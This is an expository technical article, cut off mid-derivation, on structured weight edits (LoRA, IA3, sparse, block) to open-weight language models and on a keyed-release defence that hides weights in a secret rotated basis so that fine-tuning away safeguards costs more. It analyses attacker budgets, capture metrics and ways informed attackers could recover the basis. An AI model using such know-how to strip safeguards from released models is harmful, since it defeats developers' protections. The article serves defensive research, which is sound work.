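# Structured weight edits to released models: projection, low-rank recovery and attacker budgets

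## Released weights, weight edits and the attacker's limits

Structured weight edits are changes of a fixed mathematical form that someone makes to a neural network's parameters after its developer has released them. A neural network stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by one or more weight matrices, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The intermediate lists are called hidden states, and the number of entries in each is its width, d. Large language models stack dozens of these layers in an arrangement called the transformer. Anyone who has the matrices can run the model and change it.

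Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it arbitrarily, and its developer cannot take it back, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Enough fine-tuning (further training on new examples) on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so Casper and colleagues think a technical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The quantity to measure is therefore how much of a desired change an attacker can achieve with limited resources.

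*Secret Coordinates*, Choi's 2026 report for the MIT course 6.5610, offers one framework for answering this. It is a short piece of coursework, listed in MIT's *Final Project Reports*, and the course instructions, MIT's *Final project*, call for roughly 3,500 to 4,000 words. The report is about linear models, and Choi leaves the details of real transformers to future work. Its definitions are still precise enough to apply to larger models, where they can be tested against other evidence.

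### Families of edits

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it needs a lot of memory and storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, and each fine-tuned copy takes up another 350 gigabytes. Most methods that need less fix the form of the edit in advance and train only the few numbers that the form leaves open. A method's update family is the set of edits it allows.

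LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product UVᵀ of two thin matrices, each with d rows and only r columns. (ᵀ marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns.) The layer then computes Wx + UVᵀx instead of Wx. The added matrix has rank at most r, meaning it acts along at most r independent directions, however large d is. Hu and colleagues edited two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 with r = 4, which cut the stored edit to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a full copy, and the training memory to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add UVᵀ to W, so that the edited model runs as fast as the original.

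The diagonal family is narrower still. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced IA3, which multiplies each entry of certain hidden states by its own learned factor. This is the same as multiplying the hidden state by a diagonal matrix, one with zeros off the main diagonal. The user can fold the factors into the neighbouring weight matrix W, because rescaling the entries of W's output gives the same result as rescaling its rows. For a model with eleven billion parameters, the factors took up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the model itself. In few-shot tests on a smaller model, IA3 was the only method compared that was more accurate than full fine-tuning.

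Sparse and head-local edits fall between the diagonal and the full matrix. A sparse edit changes a small number s of entries, all of them on the diagonal in Choi's version. Transformers divide their attention layers into parallel units called heads, each with its own slice of the hidden state. A head-local edit mixes coordinates only within each head, so its matrix consists of H square blocks along the diagonal, one per head. The table gives the number of free parameters for each family when the matrix is d by d.

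| Update family | Edits it allows | Free parameters | Example with d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | one factor per hidden coordinate | d | 4,096 |
| Sparse | s chosen entries | s | 100 for s = 100 |
| Block or head-local | H equal blocks on the diagonal | d²/H | 524,288 for H = 32 |
| Low-rank | matrices of rank at most r | r(2d − r) | 130,816 for r = 16 |
| Full | any matrix | d² | 16,777,216 |

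H blocks of side d/H hold H × (d/H)² = d²/H entries. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) derives the low-rank count from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of rank r into r input directions, r output directions and r strengths. Together these contain 2dr + r numbers. The directions on each side must have length one and be at right angles to one another. These requirements impose r(r + 1) conditions across both sides, leaving 2dr − r² = r(2d − r) free numbers.

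For a rank-r update to a d by d weight matrix, LoRA stores 2dr numbers, which is r² more than the update's degrees of freedom. *On characteristic rank for matrix and tensor completion* (2020) gives the reason for low-rank factorisations in general, which is that the two thin factors are not unique. Multiplying U by any invertible r by r matrix and Vᵀ by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. The surplus is 256 of 131,072 stored numbers at rank 16 and width 4,096, and it rises to half of the stored numbers at full rank.

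*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) applied several methods to a Llama 3 model with 8.03 billion parameters. IA3, a diagonal edit, trained 196,608 numbers. Rank-16 LoRA, on the same kinds of matrices, trained 14,680,064, about 75 times as many but still under 0.2% of the model. LoRA's average score across the benchmark's tasks was only about five points higher (80.1 against 74.7), so diagonal edits are worth defending against. But Belanec and colleagues also observe that practitioners mostly use LoRA and its relatives, so a defence that stops only diagonal edits leaves the most popular methods available to attackers.

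### Target change, capture and residual

Suppose some edit M*, the target change, would produce exactly the behaviour an attacker wants. If M* lies outside the attacker's update family, the attacker has to settle for a member of the family that is close to M*. Defining "close" requires a measure of distance between matrices.

The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the norm is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. The strengths in the singular value decomposition are the matrix's singular values, and the lecture notes *Low-rank approximation* state that the squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of their squares. In the example, the second row is twice the first, so the matrix acts along a single direction and has rank 1, with singular values 5 and 0. A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 3 has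 the same norm, but its singular values are 4 and 3 and its rank is 2.

An orthogonal matrix R is a square matrix that satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) sends the vector (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which still has length 1. Multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal one, on either side, leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged. Rotating the basis can therefore change the entries of a target change, but not its Frobenius norm.

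Choi grades an attacker's edit M by two numbers that add up to one:

residual = ‖M* − M‖² / ‖M*‖², and capture = 1 − residual,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Take a target with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose squared norm is 20. An attacker with only diagonal edits can copy the two 3s and must leave the two 1s. The squared distance that remains is 2, so the residual is 0.1 and the capture 0.9. Copying the diagonal is also the best that any diagonal edit can do, an instance of the general rule that the best edit in a family is the projection of the target onto it. Capture describes matrices, and it matches the accuracy of the model's outputs exactly only under idealised conditions on the weights and hidden states.

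### The keyed release

The same function can have many different weights. Choi's simplest case is a two-layer linear model, f(x) = BAx, in which A turns the input into a hidden state of width d and B turns the hidden state into the output. The developer draws a random orthogonal matrix R, keeps it secret as the key, and publishes A′ = RA and B′ = BRᵀ in place of A and B. A user who runs the published model computes

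B′A′x = BRᵀRAx = BAx,

which is the original output for every input. Only the hidden state differs: where the original model had z = Ax, the released one has Rz. The model now sits in a hidden basis.

Some edits are simple in the original basis. For example, with d = 2, let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. The edited model B(I + D)A doubles the first hidden feature and switches off the second. To get the same function from the published matrices, an editor needs B′(I + RDRᵀ)A′, because the Rᵀ in B′ and the R in A′ cancel the R and Rᵀ around D. The target change in the released coordinates is therefore M* = RDRᵀ, which for the rotation above has rows (0.28, 0.96) and (0.96, −0.28).

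The rotation turns two diagonal numbers into four nonzero entries. The squared norm is still 2, but most of it is now off the diagonal. A diagonal edit in the released basis can match only the 0.28 and the −0.28, which gives a capture of about 0.08. The key holder also sets just two numbers but captures the whole edit by undoing the rotation, applying D and rotating back. At realistic widths, RDRᵀ generally fills all d² entries, although D has only d free numbers.

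According to Choi, rotating into secret coordinates breaks locality but does not change the rank of the edit. An attacker who uses low-rank edits therefore faces a target of the same rank as before.

### The edit-forgery game

Choi turns this gap into a security definition by means of a game, as cryptographers often do. A challenger, standing in for the developer, picks a model, draws a key, publishes the transformed weights and announces an edit task. The key holder chooses an edit from the keyed family, which in the linear example means all matrices RDRᵀ with D diagonal. The attacker sees the published weights and the task but not the key, and must choose an edit from an update family U at a cost no higher than a budget B (a limit, unrelated to the weight matrix B). A scoring rule grades the attacker's edited model, and the attacker wins if the score reaches a threshold τ. The quantity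 of interest is the ratio

A_U(τ) = (least cost of reaching τ without the key, using U) / (least cost of reaching τ with the key).

Choi calls a release edit-resistant against U when this ratio is large. The ratio depends heavily on U, the family of edits the attacker may use. Suppose edits are scored by capture and measured by their number of free parameters, and the threshold is complete success, τ = 1. In the two-dimensional example, the key holder needs 2 free parameters. No diagonal edit in the released basis succeeds, so the ratio against that family is infinite. An attacker who may use any 2 by 2 matrix needs 4, so the ratio is 2.

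For a diagonal edit of width d with no zero entries, the key holder sets d numbers and the attacker needs d², so the corresponding ratio is d. Choi's table gives the attacker's count as about 2d² because it includes the entries of two square LoRA factors, but a full matrix does the same job with half as many. For d = 4,096 the ratio is 4,096, but the attacker needs 16.8 million numbers for one matrix, not far above the number Belanec and colleagues trained across a whole model with LoRA. A large ratio can mean that the key holder's edit is very small, and the attacker's may still be feasible.

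The definition does not specify how to measure cost. Parameters are one choice, and others are rank, the size of the edit, training examples, training steps and computing time. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar ratio in hours of processor time and includes the attacker's failed trial runs. It compares the protected model with the unprotected original, whereas Choi compares two editors of the same release.

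Capture can overestimate an attacker because it measures the best edit in the family, as if the attacker already knew M*. A real attacker has to find the edit from data and may do worse. Capture can also underestimate an attacker, because it covers only edits in the family, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can make other edits.

How likely an attacker is to leave the family depends on what the attacker knows, and Choi distinguishes three levels:

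- **L0, unaware.** The attacker does not know that the developer changed the basis, and runs standard fine-tuning, editing or merging tools on the published weights.
- **L1, aware without the key.** The attacker knows the method and the set of possible transformations. This attacker can respond by raising the rank, training for longer, gathering more data, or allowing edits that cross coordinates and blocks.
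- **L2, trying to recover the basis.** The attacker searches for the transformation that brings the published weights closest to a public reference model or a related checkpoint, and then edits in the recovered basis.

The small captures in the linear model apply to an attacker at L0, or one at L1 who for some reason keeps to the same narrow family. Cryptographers usually set a harder test, Kerckhoffs's principle, which Sakamoto and colleagues adopt. It requires a defence to hold against someone who knows exactly how it works and lacks only the secret. By that standard, L1 and L2 are the levels that matter, and Sakamoto and colleagues argue that informed attackers can reverse the known symmetries of network weights with negligible effort.

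Choi's keyed release is meant to provide "edit access control", which means that editing the model should take more resources without the key than with it. The release is not intended to keep the model secret, since anyone can run the published model, inspect it and learn what it computes. Choi therefore places these attacks outside the defence: full fine-tuning, LoRA of sufficient rank, prompts that elicit unwanted behaviour, direct changes to hidden states while the model runs, training a second model on the outputs of the first, and theft of the key.

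## Why the best edit in a family is a projection

Capture compares matrices, but an attacker cares about what the edited model computes. In an appendix, Choi derives the conditions under which the expected squared error of a two-layer linear model's outputs equals the squared Frobenius distance between the edit and the target. Under those conditions, the best edit in a family is the member nearest to the target.

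### From output error to matrix distance

An attacker who inserts the edit M into the released model gets the function

f(x) = B′(I + M)A′x.

The target change would give B′(I + M*)A′x instead. Write z′ = A′x for the hidden state of the released model. Both outputs contain the unedited part B′A′x, which cancels on subtraction and leaves the error

B′(M − M*)z′.

The squared length of this error is z′ᵀ(M − M*)ᵀB′ᵀB′(M − M*)z′. Since this is a single number, it equals its own trace, the trace of a square matrix being the sum of its diagonal entries. Moving factors from the front of a product to the back does not change the trace. With G = B′ᵀB′, the squared error is therefore

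tr(G(M − M*)z′z′ᵀ(M − M*)ᵀ).

Only z′z′ᵀ depends on the input. Averaging over inputs replaces it with its mean, Σ, and gives the expected loss

L(M) = tr(G(M − M*)Σ(M − M*)ᵀ).

G describes how strongly the output layer amplifies each direction of the hidden state, and Σ how strongly the inputs activate each direction. If both are the identity matrix, the loss is the trace of (M − M*)(M − M*)ᵀ, which is the sum of the squared entries of M − M*:

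L(M) = ‖M − M*‖².

The same holds if G and Σ are multiples of the identity, because that only rescales the loss. For any other G or Σ, errors in some directions count more than in others, so the distance becomes a weighted Frobenius norm.

The condition on G can hold only if the model has at least as many outputs as hidden coordinates, since the rank of B′ᵀB′ cannot exceed the number of outputs. The secret key does not affect either condition, because rotating the hidden basis by R turns G into RGRᵀ and Σ into RΣRᵀ, and this rotation leaves the identity unchanged.

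Without any edit, M = 0 and the loss is ‖M*‖². The residual is the fraction of this loss that remains after the edit, and the capture is the fraction that the edit removes.

### Linear families

A family is linear if sums and multiples of its members also belong to it. Examples include diagonal matrices, block-diagonal matrices with a fixed block layout, sparse matrices with nonzero entries only in fixed positions, and the key holder's matrices RDRᵀ.

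The proof for linear families uses right angles between matrices. The inner product ⟨X, Y⟩ of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and X and Y are at right angles, or orthogonal, if this sum is zero. The inner product of a matrix with itself is its squared Frobenius norm.

Suppose a linear family contains a matrix P such that the remainder M* − P is orthogonal to every member. For any other member M, split the error into two parts:

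M* − M = (M* − P) + (P − M).

The difference P − M belongs to the family, so the two parts are orthogonal. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖M* − M‖² = ‖M* − P‖² + ‖P − M‖².

The attacker controls only the last term, which is zero when M = P and positive for every other member of the family. P, the projection of M* onto the family, is therefore the unique best edit.

Such a P always exists. If E₁, …, E_k is an orthonormal basis of the family, then P = Σᵢ ⟨M*, Eᵢ⟩Eᵢ has the same inner product with each Eᵢ as M* does, so the remainder M* − P is orthogonal to every Eᵢ and so to the whole family. For diagonal matrices, each Eᵢ has a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so P copies the target's diagonal. For block edits, P copies the target's blocks.

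Setting M = 0 in the Pythagorean equation gives ‖M*‖² = ‖M* − P‖² + ‖P‖², and hence

capture = ‖P‖² / ‖M*‖².

An attacker whose training ends at some other member M loses exactly ‖P − M‖²/‖M*‖² of capture, so a near miss costs little.

If the target M* has rows (3, 1) and (1, −1), its squared norm is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The best diagonal edit has diagonal entries 3 and −1 and squared norm 10, so it captures 10/12, or 83%, of the target's squared norm.

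### Low-rank and sparse families

Choi states the projection result for "a linear edit family", which excludes low-rank matrices because adding two of them can give a matrix of higher rank. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have rank 1, but their sum is the identity, which has rank 2. Sparse edits are also excluded if the attacker can choose the positions, because two edits with s nonzero entries each can add up to one with 2s. Choi nevertheless plots the captures of low-rank attackers alongside those of diagonal ones, so the result needs a proof that does not rely on sums.

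The loss is still the squared distance to M*, so the best edit is still the nearest one, if a nearest one exists. Some families don't have one. For example, no matrix of rank exactly 1 is nearest to the zero matrix, because a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1 and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Allowing every rank up to r solves this problem, because a sequence of matrices of rank at most r cannot converge to a matrix of higher rank. Sparse families also contain all their limits. Both families include the zero edit, so the search can be limited to members no farther from M* than zero is. These members form a bounded set that contains its limits, so the distance reaches a minimum on it.

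Both families are also closed under scaling: multiplying an edit by a number raises neither its rank nor its count of nonzero entries. This property can take the place of linearity. Let P be a nearest member. All its multiples αP belong to the family too, and their squared distances from the target are

‖M* − αP‖² = ‖M*‖² − 2α⟨M*, P⟩ + α²‖P‖².

Since P is nearest, this expression must be smallest at α = 1. Its derivative there, 2‖P‖² − 2⟨M*, P⟩, is therefore zero, so ⟨M*, P⟩ = ‖P‖². Substituting this back with α = 1 gives

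‖M* − P‖² = ‖M*‖² − ‖P‖².

Capture is again ‖P‖²/‖M*‖². Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2021) prove this in *Finding stationary points on bounded-rank matrices* for every closed cone, meaning a set that contains its limits and all positive multiples of its members. They also show that all members nearest to M* have the same norm, so p = ‖P‖ is well defined even when P is not unique. This norm equals the largest inner product between M* and any member of norm one, unless all of these are negative. Capture is thus the squared cosine of the angle between the target and the family's best direction.

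Olikier, Gallivan and Absil (2022) note in *Low-rank optimization methods based on projected projected-gradient descent* that a truncated singular value decomposition gives a nearest matrix of rank at most r. The target above has singular values √5 + 1 and √5 − 1, about 3.24 and 1.24. The best rank-one edit keeps the larger, so its capture is 3.24²/12, or about 87%. Its rows are roughly (3.07, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.17). It comes close to three of the four entries but gives the last one the wrong sign, whereas the diagonal edit matches two entries exactly and sets the other two to zero. The rank-one edit has three free parameters, one more than the diagonal edit.

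Unlike in a linear family, the nearest edit may not be unique. If the attacker may change any two entries of this target, the best choice is the 3 and any one of the other three entries, which gives a capture of 10/12. The remainder M* − P is orthogonal to P but not necessarily to other members of the family, so the formula for how far a near miss falls short also fails.

A search can also get stuck. Suppose the attacker may change only one entry and has set the top-right entry to its correct value, 1. Every small change within the family makes this edit worse, yet it captures only 1/12, while an edit of the top-left entry captures 9/12.

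### A limit on the size of the edit

Attackers have reasons to keep an edit small even when their method would allow a large one. A large change to the weights can damage abilities that the attacker wants to keep. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the resulting rise in a model's original training loss as

½ × (norm of the weight change)² × (curvature of the loss in its direction).

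For an edit of fixed direction, half the norm would then do a quarter of the damage.

Suppose the edit's norm may be at most t. If t is at least p, the projection itself is allowed and the limit has no effect. For a smaller t, write each edit as αZ, where Z has norm one and α is the edit's size. The capture of this edit is

(2α⟨M*, Z⟩ − α²) / ‖M*‖².

For any given size, the best direction is the one with the largest inner product with M*. That is the direction of P, where the inner product is p. In this direction the capture keeps rising until α = p, so the attacker should use the whole allowance, α = t. The best edit is therefore the projection scaled down to norm t, and

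capture = (2tp − t²) / ‖M*‖².

*Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere* (Bauschke, Bui and Wang, 2017) proves an equivalent formula for convex cones, which include all linear families. The argument from direction and size extends the formula to low-rank and sparse edits.

The best edit of norm t achieves a share 1 − (1 − t/p)² of the attainable capture, p²/‖M*‖². Half the norm p gives three quarters of the attainable capture and a tenth gives 19%, so a size limit has to be strict to obstruct an attacker much. Under Watts and colleagues' approximation, an attacker who stops halfway keeps three quarters of the benefit and does a quarter of the damage.

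The order of projecting and shrinking matters. In the example, the diagonal projection has norm √10, or about 3.16. With a limit of half that, 1.58, projecting first and then shrinking gives diagonal entries 1.5 and −0.5 and captures 62.5%. Shrinking the target to norm 1.58 first and then copying its diagonal gives an edit of norm 1.44, which is below the limit, and captures 58.7%. The table compares the best edits of four families for the same target.

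| Update family | Norm of the projection, p | Capture without a size limit | Capture with norm at most 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry, position free | 3.00 | 75.0% | 58.2% |
| Diagonal | 3.16 | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| Rank one | 3.24 | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| Any 2 by 2 matrix | 3.46 | 100% | 70.5% |

Limiting the size of edits narrows the gap in capture between families. When t is very small, the t² term is negligible and capture is proportional to p instead of p², so a keyed release gives its owner less of an advantage. In the two-dimensional rotation example, the key holder captures 13.6% and the diagonal attacker 3.5% with edits of norm at most 0.1. The ratio is about 4, compared with almost 13 when edit size is unlimited.

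### What the derivation assumes

Besides the conditions on G and Σ, the derivation assumes a squared loss, a linear path from the edit to the output, and a single fixed target.

The linear path is the least realistic of these for a transformer. In Choi's model only a single matrix, B′, follows the edit, whereas in a transformer the changed hidden state passes through further layers with nonlinear functions, which can magnify some small errors and suppress others. A good match inside one layer can therefore be misleading. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), a fitted replacement for the first feed-forward block of a Pythia language model reproduced the block's output with an R² of 0.92, leaving 8% of the variance unexplained. Putting the replacement into the model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52 points. The same paper finds early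 blocks critical almost regardless of how well a linear map fits them, so an error of a given relative size can matter far more in one layer than in another.

Editing several layers breaks the assumption even without nonlinear functions. If an attacker edits two successive hidden layers of a linear network, the output contains

C(I + M₂)B(I + M₁)A,

and multiplying this out produces the term CM₂BM₁A, in which the edits multiply each other. The loss is no longer quadratic in the two edits together, and projecting each layer's target separately need not give the best pair. The two thin factors of a LoRA edit also multiply each other, but this does not affect the result for a single layer, because the output is linear in their product. It does affect how training finds that product.

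Fixing the target is also a simplification, since many edits may produce behaviour the attacker would accept. A family that captures little of one M* may still capture much of another.

### Other losses and small edits

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct next token. For small edits, a second-order expansion turns this or any other smooth loss into a quadratic one. List the entries of the edit in a vector δ. Near the released weights,

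loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where the gradient g contains the slopes of the loss at the released weights and the Hessian H its second derivatives. If the loss curves upward in every direction, completing the square gives

loss(δ) ≈ constant + ½(δ − δ*)ᵀH(δ − δ*), with δ* = −H⁻¹g.

This is half a weighted squared distance from δ*, which replaces the target change. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H is a multiple of the identity and the distance weights every direction equally. The best edit in a family is then again the ordinary projection of δ* onto that family, and δ* points straight down the gradient.

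The expansion leaves out terms that grow at least as the cube of the edit's size, while the terms it keeps grow at most as the square. The omitted terms therefore dominate sooner or later. Consider a model that chooses between two answers, and let u be the logarithm of the odds it gives the one the attacker wants. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which keeps falling as u grows. Its expansion around u = 0 is

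0.693 − u/2 + u²/8,

which has a minimum at u = 2 and then rises. At u = 4 the expansion is back at 0.693, as if the edit had achieved nothing, although the true loss has fallen to 0.018. The quadratic version has created a fixed target where the original loss had none.

One can also expand the loss around the target, where the gradient is zero. The loss above its minimum is again half a weighted squared distance. This version is accurate for edits close to M*. An edit with a capture of 2% is nearly as far from the target as no edit, so the approximation is accurate for it only if M* is itself a small change.

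A result about compression supports this version for small errors in a real model. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which adds rounding errors. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting rise in perplexity is approximately a sum over layers. Each layer contributes a constant times its squared Frobenius error divided by the squared norm of its weights. The original weights are the target here. The proof assumes that they are a local minimum of perplexity and that the curvature, after rescaling by the layer's norm, is nearly equal in all directions within a layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions were accurate from eight bits per weight down to about three, below which the errors were too large. However, rounding errors are spread over many directions, so the effects of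 unusually sensitive directions tend to average out, whereas an attacker's edit may concentrate on those directions.

Watts and colleagues tested the expansion on the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. They fine-tuned language models with 60 million parameters on program code and compared the loss on the original training data with the quadratic prediction. The two agreed closely at small learning rates and diverged as the rate increased. The prediction was usually too high, so larger edits did less damage than predicted. Agreement was also worse for models that had been pretrained for longer.

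Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested the assumption of a linear path separately from that of a quadratic loss. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, then continued training from intermediate checkpoints on simplified versions of the problem. One version made the model linear in its weights but kept the cross-entropy loss, and another also made the loss quadratic. They measured how long each version kept predicting the true fall in loss to within 10%. In runs with 64 sequences per step, the linear version starting from the halfway checkpoint stayed accurate for 1% of the total training budget, while the quadratic version failed almost at once. From the 80% checkpoint, the linear version stayed accurate for 7.1% of the budget and the quadratic version for 5.2%.

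From the end of training, both versions held for 9.4% of the budget, close to the 10% maximum that the experiment could detect. The late checkpoints are the relevant comparison because an attacker also starts from a finished model. But these runs continued ordinary pretraining, and the approximation may fail much sooner for an attacker who trains towards a new behaviour.

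## Diagonal, sparse and block edits in a hidden basis

Each entry adds its own squared error to the distance, so the best diagonal edit keeps the target's diagonal and the best block edit keeps its blocks. The capture is the share of the target's squared norm in those positions.

An attacker who may change any s entries also has to choose their positions. For any choice, the best edit copies the target at those positions, and the residual consists of the remaining entries. The residual is smallest when the edit keeps the s entries with the largest absolute values. *Flexible Multi-layer Sparse Approximations of Matrices and Applications* (2015) proves this for edits of norm one, where the kept entries also have to be rescaled to that norm. The same proof covers a separate limit for each group of entries, such as each row, in which case the edit keeps the largest entries of each group. When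 entries tie for the last position, there are several nearest matrices, as in the earlier two-entry example. *Restricted normal cones and sparsity optimization with affine constraints* (2012) proves this in general. Choi's sparse edits may change only the diagonal, so the best one keeps the s largest diagonal entries.

What a hidden basis does to these attackers depends on where it puts the large entries of the target.

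### The diagonal theorem

Let D₀ be a diagonal matrix with entries c₁, …, c_d that sum to zero. Such a matrix is called trace-free. As an edit, it strengthens some hidden features and weakens others, with no overall change of scale. The developer draws the key R uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, which means that multiplying R by any fixed orthogonal matrix leaves its probability distribution unchanged. (Mathematicians call this the Haar distribution.) The target in the released coordinates is M* = RD₀Rᵀ. Choi's theorem gives the average capture of the best diagonal edit over all keys:

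expected capture = 2/(d + 2).

The proof starts from a single diagonal entry of M*. If x = (x₁, …, x_d) is the corresponding row of R, the entry is

c₁x₁² + c₂x₂² + … + c_d x_d².

The row has length one, so the squares x_j² add up to one and the entry is an average of the original c's weighted by these squares. At large widths the random weights are spread over many features, so the entry is usually close to zero, the plain average of the c's. How close can be calculated from the fourth moments of x.

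The row x is a random unit vector, equally likely to point in any direction. Write m₄ for the average of x₁⁴ and m₂₂ for the average of x₁²x₂². By symmetry, these averages are the same for any other coordinates. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees does not change the distribution, so (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has the same fourth moment as x₁. Expanding its fourth power gives

m₄ = (2m₄ + 6m₂₂)/4.

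The terms with odd powers have dropped out, because flipping the sign of one coordinate does not change the distribution either. It follows that m₄ = 3m₂₂. A second equation comes from the length of x. Squaring x₁² + … + x_d² = 1 and averaging gives

d·m₄ + d(d − 1)·m₂₂ = 1.

Together the two equations yield

m₂₂ = 1/(d(d + 2)) and m₄ = 3/(d(d + 2)).

*A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019) lists the same values among the moments of random orthogonal matrices. *Distances between Random Orthogonal Matrices and Independent Normals* (2017) derives such moments in a similar way, from the fact that the rows have unit length, are orthogonal to each other and are interchangeable.

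The average square of the diagonal entry is now

m₄ Σ c_j² + m₂₂ Σ c_j c_k,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k. Because the c's sum to zero, the square of their sum is also zero, and so the second sum equals −Σ c_j². Since Σ c_j² = ‖D₀‖², the average is

(m₄ − m₂₂)‖D₀‖² = 2‖D₀‖²/(d(d + 2)).

The squares of the d diagonal entries of M* sum to 2‖D₀‖²/(d + 2) on average. The rotation doesn't change the target's norm, so dividing by ‖D₀‖² gives the theorem, with an expected residual of d/(d + 2).

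The expected capture is 33% at d = 4, 3.0% at d = 64 and 0.05% at d = 4,096. With the key, the same number of parameters captures 100%.

The diagonal makes up 1/d of the entries but holds 2/(d + 2) of the squared norm, or nearly 2/d. The remaining d/(d + 2) is spread over d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries. The average square of a diagonal entry is therefore 2(d − 1)/d times that of an off-diagonal one, almost double at large widths.

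*Random orthonormal bases of spaces of high dimension* (Zelditch, 2012), a study of quantum chaos, gives the corresponding average for complex numbers. In the complex case, the diagonal keeps on average 1/(d + 1) of the squared norm of a trace-free matrix, about half as much as in the real case. A complex entry has a real and an imaginary part, so its squared size varies less than that of a real entry, and the weighted averages on the diagonal stay closer to zero.

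For d = 2, rotating the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 by an angle θ gives the matrix with rows (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and (sin 2θ, −cos 2θ). Its squared norm is 2, of which 2cos² 2θ lies on the diagonal, so the capture is cos² 2θ. The average over all angles is 1/2, which agrees with 2/(2 + 2). Reflections give the same captures because they only change the signs of the off-diagonal entries. The earlier example, the rotation with entries 0.8 and 0.6, has cos 2θ = 0.28 and a capture of 0.08, so it hides the edit much better than average.

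### Uniform rescaling

The theorem excludes edits that scale every feature by the same factor, because no rotation can hide them. For such an edit, μI, the released version is

R(μI)Rᵀ = μRRᵀ = μI,

and an attacker can reproduce it with a single number.

Any diagonal edit D is the sum of a uniform part μI, where μ is the average of its entries, and a trace-free part D₀. The two parts are orthogonal both before and after the rotation, since the inner product of I with RD₀Rᵀ is the trace of D₀, which is zero. Their squared norms therefore add up. Let u be the uniform part's share of the total, dμ²/‖D‖², which is also the squared mean of the entries divided by their mean square. The diagonal attacker captures the uniform part in full and the rest at the rate in the theorem:

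expected capture = u + (1 − u) × 2/(d + 2).

An edit that switches off k of the d features has −1 in k places on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which gives u = k/d. If it switches off half the features, a diagonal attacker captures at least 50% under every key, at any width.

But this attacker has gained very little. The captured part is −½I, which halves the linear model's output for every input and affects all features equally. For diagonal edits, the capture of the trace-free part alone better indicates whether an attacker has achieved the edit's purpose. Choi likewise limits the claim that capture vanishes to the "non-scalar" part of the edit.

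### Sparse edits after the rotation

Choi's summary table describes the capture of a sparse diagonal attacker only as "small", but it is easy to estimate for an edit that switches off one feature. Let x now be the column of R for this feature. The released target is −xxᵀ, with entries −x_i x_j, so its largest entry in magnitude is always on the diagonal. That magnitude is the largest squared coordinate of x, typically about 0.0035 at d = 4,096. An attacker who changes only that entry captures the square of this number, around 0.001%, while the key holder captures everything by setting one number. By the formula above with k = 1, an attacker who sets all 4,096 diagonal entries can expect to capture 3/(d + 2), or 0.07%.

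Attackers do better if they can choose positions anywhere in the matrix. Suppose the edit is trace-free and involves many features, so that the entries of M* behave roughly like normally distributed random numbers. At width 4,096, the largest 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries hold about 0.37% of the squared norm, nearly eight times as much as the diagonal. This share is still tiny, and to capture it the attacker would need to know which entries are the largest.

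### Block edits

For block edits, Choi counts dimensions. With H blocks of size q = d/H, the block family has a fraction 1/H of the full matrix's free parameters. A rotation that mixes the coordinates thoroughly should leave about the same fraction of a typical block edit inside the released blocks:

capture ≈ 1/H.

The rotation has to mix coordinates across heads, which may not be possible in a real transformer. A rotation within each head keeps a head-local edit head-local, so it hides nothing from this attacker.

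The count is an approximation. For diagonal edits, where q = 1 and H = d, it gives 1/d, while the exact average is 2/(d + 2). The exact averages follow from a symmetry argument that is not in Choi's report.

Every square matrix M is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another: a multiple of the identity, a symmetric matrix with trace zero, and an antisymmetric matrix, which changes sign when transposed. Replacing M by RMRᵀ, where R is a rotation, turns each part into another matrix of the same kind, because the transpose of RMRᵀ is RMᵀRᵀ and its trace is the trace of M. This is the finest split that all rotations preserve. *Real Randomized Benchmarking* (Hashagen, Flammia and colleagues, 2018) uses it to analyse errors in quantum computers.

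A random rotation therefore has no preferred direction within any one kind. Let N be the number of free parameters of all d by d matrices of that kind. For any two such matrices X and Y, the average over keys is

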